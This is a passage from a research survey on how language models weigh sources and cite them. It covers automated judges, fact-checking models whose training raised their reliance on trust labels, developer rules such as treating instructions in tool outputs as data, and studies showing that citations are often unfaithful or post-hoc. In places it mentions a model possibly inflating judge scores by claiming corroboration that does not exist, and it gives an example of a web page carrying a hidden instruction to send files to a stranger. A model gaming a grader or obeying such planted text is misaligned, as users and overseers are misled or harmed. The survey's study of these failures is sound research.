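| 3 | Sources not independent | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | Conflict missed | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Consensus misstated, or conflict not attributed | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | Conflict badly resolved | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | Passed every check | 25 | 50 |

The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of this rise came from the top row, because the model had often cited nothing before training. Without the answers labelled 1, the mean rose only from 3.9 to 4.3. But the model seems to have learned more than to add citations. Of the answers that reached the independence check, 43% failed it before training and 35% afterwards. Twice as many answers passed every check after training, though they were still only a tenth of the total.

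The judge receives a question, the search results and an answer with citations. It can confirm that a cited document exists and is on topic, and that the answer mentions a disagreement found in the documents, but it can't confirm that the answer is true. If two independent pages are both wrong and no other search result contradicts them, an answer that cites them can get full marks.

The judge's verdict on independence also depends on clues in the text, such as matching quotations, identical figures and phrases like "according to". So if two writers each rephrased a press release without mentioning it, the judge would probably count two roots. For the sixth check, its instructions rank official documents highest, followed by research institutions, credible media, companies and personal blogs. That order is sensible on average, but it would favour Harnley's council over an eyewitness on the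 size of the crowd.

Gemini applied the same six checks as the small judge, so its grades can reveal mistakes the small judge made in applying the rules, but not faults in the rules themselves. The answering model may also have learned to claim corroboration where none existed. If all the support in a question's search results has one origin, no honest answer can score above 3. The researchers propose using this ceiling to detect inflated scores, but the table doesn't report those questions separately.

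Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, built a simpler automated measure of how an answer handles disagreement. A model splits the answer into separate claims and decides whether each document supports each claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. One version of the score is, for each claim,

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

averaged over all the claims, with lower scores better. The classification is good. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether a claim faced conflicting evidence in 93.5% of cases. In a sample of 50 errors, 28 turned out to be mistakes in the benchmark's own labels.

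The formula, however, counts every document equally. With the register and the three web pages, "2 May" scores 3/4 and "16 May" scores 1/4. Lower is better, so the wrong date gets the better score. An answer that gave both dates and said where each came from would score 0, because a document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it. The measure therefore rewards a model for admitting that sources disagree, but not for finding out which one is right.

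### When training strengthened a shortcut

The strongest evidence against relying on ordinary rewards comes from *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, a study of fact-checking models. Each model received a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with the name of its source and a trust label. The model returned a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), its confidence, and a decision on whether to search for more evidence.

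The researchers believe that the content of the evidence should determine the model's verdict, while the labels should affect only its confidence and its tendency to search. To test this, they swapped the "high" and "low" labels and left the evidence and source names unchanged, so any difference in the model's output must come from the labels. They ran the test on 1,584 claims from three datasets and counted changes of verdict when the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap.

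One claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from the agency's website, 5,396 and 5,872. With "high" labels, a model answered "supported" with 95% confidence and didn't request a search. With "low" labels, it answered "not enough information" with 30% to 50% confidence, depending on the training run, and requested more evidence.

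Confidence and search moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. Verdicts often changed too. The next table shows results on the main dataset before and after a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, cited evidence and the right format.

| Model | Verdict changed | Between supported and refuted | To or from "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|
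| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% |

The larger model became more dependent on the labels in all six combinations of dataset and prompt, and in every training run, although trust was not part of the reward. On the main dataset its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%, a change small enough for a developer to overlook.

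Stating the rule in the prompt made the results worse, raising the trained 4B model's verdict changes from 8.9% to 20.0%. Nearly all of these changes involved "not enough information", and the same prompt advised against a definite verdict when only low-trust evidence was available, so the model may have been following that advice.

As a remedy, the researchers trained the models on every claim twice, once with its original labels and once with the labels exchanged, and rewarded the same verdict both times. In the model with 4 billion weights, this cut verdict changes from 8.9% to 7.8%, though the model's confidence still responded to the labels. It also helped when the researchers removed the labels altogether, which the training had not included. But it didn't reduce switches between "supported" and "refuted", and in the model with 8 billion weights it had no detectable effect on the overall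 rate. The researchers point out that the larger model's learning rate was a quarter of the smaller one's, which may have weakened the remedy.

The experiment was small, with 311 training claims and 25 steps. Every training claim with a low-trust source was false, so the model should have learned to answer "refuted" when it saw a low label. Oddly, it mostly learned to withhold judgement. It answered "not enough information" to 26% of claims after training, up from 16% before, so part of the increase may reflect a general tendency to abstain.

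### Should a label change the verdict?

The study treats any change of verdict as an error, but by Bayes' rule some of the changes were probably reasonable. Suppose a report from a high-trust source has a likelihood ratio of 9 and one from a low-trust source has a ratio of 1.5. Starting from even odds, a supporting report makes a claim 90% probable if it comes from the high-trust source and 60% probable if it comes from the low-trust one. A fact-checker who says "supported" only above 75% should say it in the first case and "not enough information" in the second.

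The case for changing the verdict is stronger when sources conflict. If the high-trust source supports the claim and the low-trust source denies it, the odds are 9/1.5, or 6 to 1 in favour. If both labels are informative, swapping them makes the odds 6 to 1 against, and the verdict should reverse. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Sol always changed its answer when two observers exchanged track records, behaviour that would count as a failure in the fact-checking study.

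Under Bayes' rule, if every source supports a claim and all their reliability labels drop from high to low, the evidence becomes weaker but still favors the claim. A model that started from even odds might end up undecided, but it would have no reason to answer "refuted". A model that started with a low probability for the claim could reasonably return to judging it false, but the prompt asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim, not for the model's overall judgment. Some of the switches between "supported" and "refuted" are therefore hard to defend, and the remedy didn't reduce them.

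Much of the disagreement is about whether the verdict concerns what the documents support or what actually happened. Reliability is irrelevant to what the documents support, since Harnley's register supports 2 May whatever label somebody gives it. But a fact-checker trying to establish when the bridge opened loses evidence by ignoring reliability.

The researchers' best argument is that labels come from an outside service, may be wrong or out of date, and might be open to tampering. Bayes' rule can account for this, because a label that attackers can change is weak evidence and should have little effect. The test also paired some labels with source names that contradicted them. For example, a good judge of sources would have questioned a "low" label on a government agency reporting its own figures.

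But the proposed remedy teaches a model that source labels should never affect its verdict, which is right only when the labels are worthless. The researchers call their rule a design choice and accept that abstaining when trust is low might be better for a system that passes undecided claims to human fact-checkers. By that standard, the trained 8B model improved in one respect, because it switched between "supported" and "refuted" less often than before. The experiment shows that rewarding correct verdicts can make a model depend more on source labels, but it is less clear whether the model became worse at judging evidence.

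### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how their models should treat sources. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement about search results, documents and tool outputs. It suggests that Claude might trust an established programming tool unless it appears faulty, and be sceptical of low-quality websites. Anthropic also wants Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this means disagreeing with an official scientific or government body.

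Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, and a model should treat any instructions inside them as information, not as commands. This rule protects against hidden instructions, such as an order on a web page to send someone's files to a stranger, but not against false claims. A model could follow it perfectly and still believe the same page when it gives 16 May as the date of the bridge. OpenAI separately asks its models to be accurate and to express uncertainty.

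Such documents record what a developer wants and help outsiders hold the developer to it, but they are not evidence that a model can do it. "Be sceptical of low-quality websites" is good advice for a model that can recognise them, but Ashkinaze and colleagues' results suggest that many models can't do so reliably. Instructions can also have unintended effects, as when a warning about misinformation stopped Gemini from acting on many genuine notices. Testing whether Anthropic's sentence about unreliable websites makes any difference would require comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it, on sources whose reliability is already known.

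## Do a model's citations show what its answer rests on?

If a model cites its sources, readers can judge those sources themselves and make up for some of the model's poor judgement. This works only if the cited page exists, the page supports the statement (citation support), and the model relied on the page to produce the statement (citation faithfulness).

Suppose a model learned in training, from the travel blog, that Harnley's footbridge opened on 16 May. Someone asks about the bridge, and a search returns the council's register and the local-history page. The model answers with the date from the blog, then cites the local-history page because it gives the same date. A careful reader opens that page, decides that its writer seems to know the town, and accepts the date. The reader has evaluated a source that didn't affect the answer, and doesn't know that the date came from the blog.

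### Pages that don't exist

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from eight search assistants and two research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. It counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. Between 3% and 13% of links were invented, depending on the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate and also gave the most links, about 113 per question. OpenAI's research agent invented only 3.5%. The archive is incomplete, so some links counted as invented may once have led to real pages.

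When GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could run a link checker before finishing an answer, dead links fell below 1% for all three, down from 16% for GPT-5.1. The much smaller GPT-5 nano used the same checker but kept proposing links the checker had already flagged.

Counting invented references is also error-prone. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in survey papers about language models were invented. The corrected version, which took the reference lists of 50 such papers from their source files, put the figure at about 0.14%.

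### Pages that don't support the statement

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations that AI agents gave while working on unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% of the identifiers were invented, but 15.9% of the real citations pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim.

Researchers usually measure citation support with two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that have a supporting citation. Here is an invented answer about Harnley's bridge:

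| Statement | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The footbridge opened on 2 May 1931. | Council register | Yes |
| It replaced a ferry. | Local-history page | Yes |
| About 400 people came to the opening. | Council register | No |
| It cost £900. | None | – |
| It is still in use. | None | – |

Two of the three citations support their statements, so precision is 67%. Two of the five statements have support, so recall is 40%. If the model had given only the register citation for the opening date, precision would have been 100% and recall 20%, so neither number means much alone.

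Both numbers also give every statement equal weight. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which told the reader nothing new, and none to the answer, "three months".

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes two studies from 2023 that shaped this kind of testing. Tianyu Gao and colleagues used precision and recall to evaluate systems that write text with citations. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited commercial search engines that write their own answers and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in those answers.

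Medical answers did no better. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked five models 1,200 questions and used an automated system, SourceCheckup, to check more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 judged whether the sources supported the statements, and it agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to Everything PR News' *The Citation Accuracy Crisis*, the main finding of the published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), was that 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. This standard is strict because one unsupported statement makes the whole response fail. If each statement independently had a 95% chance of being supported, about 40% of ten-statement responses would still fail.

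Later audits also found high error rates:

- **Research agents and search engines.** Venkit, Zhou and Laban (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.
- **News.** For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, the German broadcaster, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions.
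- **Google's AI Overviews.** The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an audit of 4,326 searches by Oumi, an AI start-up. The overviews were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

Google says Oumi's study has "serious holes", and Oumi used its own model to judge whether the linked pages supported the answers. If the figures are roughly right, though, many correct answers rested on something other than those pages. The system could have used what it learned in training, or a page that it read but didn't cite.

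Error rates from different audits are hard to compare because they depend on the checker. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), an AI auditor caught every citation that the researchers had deliberately pointed at the wrong paper and raised no false alarms on the untouched citations, but real mistakes may be subtler. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a checker set to catch 90% of easy mismatches caught only 37% of the harder cases that people had labelled as unsupported.

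Current models still exaggerate what their sources contain. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions taken from papers too new for the models to have seen. In 43 cases, a model described a cited paper as answering the question or all but one key part of it. In 34 of those cases, the paper was much less relevant. When Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 descriptions. As with judging sources, the models were able to catch most of these errors but didn't do so when writing their answers.

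### Does it matter which page the model used?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from parametric knowledge and then finds a document to match. They expect this to be hard to spot, because the answer and citation can look the same whether or not the document affected the answer.

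Some researchers don't think a citation has to show what the model's answer rests on. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) argue in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* that models should cite their training data, but they care only that the citation supports the answer, so that people can verify it. People often cite sources this way too, and readers don't object. For example, someone who remembers a date from school may look it up afterwards and cite an encyclopedia.

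This is a good argument when the reader examines the source thoroughly and the model has chosen it fairly. But a model that looks for agreement will usually find it. If it could find a matching page for 16 May as easily as for 2 May, the presence of a citation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for either date. The page itself may still be evidence, but the reader doesn't see the register that the model passed over. If the citations are unfaithful, someone who found ten good ones might also wrongly conclude that the model relies on good sources.

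### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia.

1. The model answered each question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
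3. The model answered again. The altered passage replaced its original if that was one of the five, while an altered random passage was added as an extra one.

The added phrase was too short to be evidence for anything, so a model that cited passages for their content should have ignored it. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random passage, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

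These figures don't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment covered one model and one set of questions, under conditions designed to provoke the behaviour. The researchers also assumed that adding the phrase didn't change how the model reached its answer, and they say they would have to look inside the model to verify this.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they added no phrase. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. If a test counts any citation of such a passage, the rate without the phrase is 100% by definition. The rate with the phrase was 79% to 90%, which looks alarming but doesn't show whether the model post-rationalised. Wallat and colleagues' 55% may have the same problem, if they counted citations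 this way.

Khan and Bhuyan's main test used relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, and counted only citations for the same statement. In one case Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

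They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
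| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The extra training didn't make citations more faithful, and R-Search was clearly worse on the web pages. This isn't surprising, since the agents' training didn't penalize wrong citations. The result supports rewarding the use of evidence separately, as Zhao and colleagues do. However, the test could have missed a change of a few points, and the agents had to answer from five fixed passages although they had been trained to search for their own.

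Khan and Bhuyan admit another reading of their results. The words they added really were in the cartoon passage, so a model told to answer only from the passages might have been following instructions by citing it. The test is good evidence that the model chooses citations partly by matching words, but weaker evidence about where the answer came from.

### Changing the facts in the document

Researchers can test whether an answer came from a document by changing the document and seeing whether the answer changes too. The simplest test is to remove the document, and *ProvenAI* (2026) defines a document's influence this way. But if two passages contain the same date, removing one may not change the answer, even if the model used that passage.

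In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one in every passage and asked the question again. A model that gave the false date had used the passages, while one that repeated the original date had answered from what it learned in training. For example, they changed the year of *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952 throughout the passages. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three of the altered passages for it.

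The rate of such answers rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion weights) to 13.3% in the largest (14 billion), and was 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion weights, 89% to 100% of these answers had a citation, about the same share as among answers that came from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell the two kinds of answer apart by whether they have a citation.

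These rates are lower than Wallat and colleagues' partly because the tests measure different things. The rates also depend on small details of the test. Abbas and colleagues first changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read "2016 Summer Olympics" in a title. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Qwen2.5-7B also ignored the false date more often when it was further from the true one. It did so 4.6% of the time when the date was 2 to 5 years out, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years out. Some of the behavior the test detects is therefore reasonable. A reader who knows anything about films should reject a passage that dates one to the eighteenth century, but shouldn't then cite that passage for a different date.

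In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the date in the passages, the date it had learned in training, and a warning that the source looked wrong. This is better, and close to what a historian would do, because readers can see both the evidence and the doubt.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect the unfaithful citations with standard programs that judge whether one text supports another, but the programs did no better than chance. The researchers explain that a model answering from parametric knowledge picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so there is no mismatch to find. That explanation is sound for ordinary use, but it doesn't fit their experiment, where no passage still contained the original date. A better checker should have detected that a passage containing 1952 doesn't support the answer 1977.

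A more basic limit of their test is that it creates a conflict between the passages and the model's parametric knowledge, while in ordinary use the two usually agree. Of 220 facts that Qwen2.5-7B could state without any passages, it followed the altered passages on 191. So a model that can state a fact won't necessarily rely on that knowledge when given passages. But a model that follows a passage contradicting its parametric knowledge might still answer from that knowledge when the two agree, and the test can't measure how often that happens.

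### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that decide whether to add a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a one-line document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document. They then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured which pieces made a citation more or less likely.

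The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. When the researchers amplified the parts of the model they had identified, it added over 90% of the citations it had left out, and its answers barely changed. Citing seems to be partly separate from answering, which would explain how Khan and Bhuyan could move a citation without changing the answer. The experiment used one fairly small model and very simple documents, so larger models may work differently.

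Zyskind found signs that a paper can affect the answers of much newer models even when it isn't among the documents they have just read. When he replaced the closest paper in a model's reading list with a less relevant one, the model became less likely to describe an open question as partly studied. The drop was 47 percentage points if the model didn't recall the missing paper, but only 14 if it did.

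In a research agent, the model that writes the report may work from other models' notes, so the report can cite a page that its writer never saw. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tries two ways to address this in one such system, AI-Q. One forbids the writing model to use information without a citation, and the other gives it excerpts from the cited pages instead of the notes.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

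If an answer came from parametric knowledge, its real source is somewhere in the training text. Training a model to name that source, as Khalifa and colleagues did, is one approach. Another is to search the training text afterwards, as Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) do in *OLMoTrace*, a tool for the Allen Institute's open models:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text.
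2. It keeps those made up of the most improbable words, which favours long and unusual stretches.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the question and the answer.

OLMoTrace indexes the text in sorted order, so it can search 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds. When a model wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace found documents containing those words. It can also give the original web address for most pretraining documents. Readers can use the documents and addresses to do some of the external criticism that an answer alone doesn't allow.

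Liu and colleagues warn that an exact match between an answer and a training document is not evidence that the document caused the answer, and that readers shouldn't treat it as a citation. Many documents give the date of the Space Needle, for example, so the model would probably have learned it without any particular one. The document that most influenced the answer may also have used different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, because it broke up the exact matches.

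For Harnley, the tool might find "opened on 16 May 1931" on the quiz site, although the model had learned the date mainly from the blog, which worded it differently. To prove that the blog was responsible, researchers would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the answer changed. *TRAK* (2023) describes the aim of fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. Researchers can estimate this without retraining, but Liu and colleagues say the classic method, influence functions, takes too much computation for trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace also needs the complete training text, which most commercial developers don't release.

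### Faithful citations to bad sources

In another test, Abbas and colleagues altered passages to date the first iPhone to 1967. Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on 29 June 1967 and cited two of the altered passages. The citations were faithful and supported the answer, even though it was absurd.

A source's credibility therefore needs a separate test. In *Assessing Web Search*, Vykopal (2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims about subjects prone to misinformation, scoring the credibility of their sources separately from whether the sources supported the answers. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more unreliable ones on sensitive subjects. The Decoder reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common of the 5,380 sources that Google's overviews cited in Oumi's audit.

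If a model reads only the travel blog, answers 16 May and cites the blog, its citation is faithful. The reader knows where the date came from, but the only evidence they have for it is a blog written about eighty years after the bridge opened.
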